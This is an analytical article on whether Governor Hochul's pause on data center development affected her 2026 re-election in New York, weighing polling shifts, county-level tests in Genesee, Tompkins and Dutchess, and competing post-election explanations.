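Hochul's lead halved between June and August, but mostly because the polls counted different groups of voters, so the ten-point fall is weak evidence that the pause hurt her. Republicans made up 22 percent of the registered voters in June and 31 percent of the likely voters in August. Applying June's results for each party to August's mix of parties gives a lead of about 13 points, which leaves only about three points of the fall to explain. Those three points could be sampling error, since the August poll of 811 voters had a margin of error of 4.2 points on each candidate's share.

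Siena Research Institute polls showed Hochul's lead growing by five points between September and late October, while Quinnipiac polls showed it shrinking by five. Her average lead across the two pollsters was 14 points in both months. Lewis called her October performance "much stronger" than in September, but two polls of this size can easily differ by five points by chance, because the uncertainty in a lead is nearly twice that in one candidate's share.

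Campaigning on the pause may have helped Hochul even though her polling average stayed flat. In August 2022 she led her Republican opponent, Lee Zeldin, by 14 points, but she won by only six. A better message may have helped her avoid a similar slide in 2026, although a less popular Republican president would explain it just as well.

Hochul was also far ahead before she supported a pause. She led by 13 to 26 points among registered voters in every poll the institute took from December 2025 through June 2026, and for most of that time she wanted to attract data centers.

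A Democrat did not need a data center policy to be well ahead in New York in 2026, and other Democrats' leads give a rough idea of how Hochul might have done without hers. In August, Attorney General Letitia James led by 18 points and Comptroller Tom DiNapoli by 23, and voters preferred a Democrat to a Republican for Congress by 16. By September, James's lead had fallen to 13 points and the congressional lead to 11, while DiNapoli's remained at 23. Hochul's lead was still the smallest, at nine. The comparison is imperfect because the candidates had different records and opponents, and Hochul might have trailed further behind her party without the pause.

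### The result and the disputed counties

Hochul won easily on November 3. In 2022 she had beaten Zeldin by 53 to 47 percent, and the last two polls of the 2026 race showed her leading by more than twice that margin. If the result matched those polls, her margin grew by about eight points, and voters who considered data centers the most important issue could account for at most half of that gain by switching sides.

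Results in the counties where developers wanted to build might offer a better test. Stream proposed a data center at STAMP in Genesee County, and TeraWulf proposed one on Cayuga Lake in Tompkins County. In Dutchess County, residents of East Fishkill had organized against Treetop's proposal. The test would subtract the statewide change in Hochul's margin since 2022 from the change in each county. If her margin rose eight points statewide and eleven in Genesee, for example, the county would have moved three points further toward her than New York as a whole.

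Even a difference of that size could not prove that the pause caused it. The three counties differ in many ways besides having a disputed project:

- Genesee is mostly rural and Republican, so Hochul had many voters there to win over. The county's own development agency was also recruiting the data center, and people who wanted the jobs had a reason to vote against her.
- Tompkins includes Ithaca and Cornell University and votes heavily Democratic. She had less room to gain there, even if the pause was very popular.
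- Dutchess is more competitive, and nearby House races brought money and volunteers to the Hudson Valley. East Fishkill had also adopted its own moratorium before Hochul acted, so grateful residents could have credited the town board.

County totals would also hide what happened near the sites. A strong reaction in the town of Alabama would barely change Genesee County's total, and a swing in that total could come from people who had never heard of the project. A fairer comparison would match precincts near a proposed data center with similar precincts elsewhere. It would still have to account for developers not choosing sites at random.

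The polls allow a cruder version of the same test. Most of the large proposals were upstate, so a strong local effect should have helped Hochul more there than downstate. She led upstate by one point in June, then trailed by one in August and by three in September. In the downstate suburbs, she went from 11 points ahead to eight behind and then two ahead, swings that mostly reflect small samples. The upstate figures are steadier and show no surge toward her after the order, though they would not capture an effect limited to a few towns.

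### Explanations after the election

Some commentators gave data centers much of the credit for Hochul's win. The day after the vote, Viera (2026), in *Data centers became decisive issue for NYS voters*, noted her "convincing victory following her moratorium", but she had also led comfortably before the moratorium. Rasmussen Reports went further and said opposition to data centers had "a huge impact" on the midterms across the country. Its figure of 57 percent is the share of people who would oppose a data center nearby, which is not evidence that the issue changed their votes.

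*Data center backlash becomes part of New York’s post-election debate* recounts a Times Union analysis in which two political consultants disagreed about the role of data centers in the race. Dan Kranz, a Republican, argued that Hochul used the restrictions to counter attacks over affordability. Vincent Casale attributed the result mainly to the national political environment and denied that data centers had materially changed the race.

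Casale has the stronger evidence. Other Democrats on the ballot had leads at least as large as Hochul's, and in September 62 percent of likely voters disapproved of Trump. Kranz's argument is harder to test, but it could still be right even though few voters put data centers first. The pause gave Hochul an answer to Blakeman's attacks over electric bills, which could have helped her keep voters whose main concern was something else.

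Campaigns elsewhere evidently thought opposing data centers would win votes. A Pew analysis of October political ads on Facebook and Instagram found that 57 percent of those mentioning data centers expressed opposition to them, while only 3 percent clearly supported them. The ads are good evidence of what candidates believed voters wanted to hear, but candidates also spend money on messages that change few votes.

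Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, was more cautious. Its article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that, across the country, AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In a local referendum on a data center, people vote mostly on their opinion of data centers. New Yorkers choosing a governor also had to consider Trump, taxes, immigration and the candidates themselves, so they could think Hochul was right about the pause without giving it much weight.
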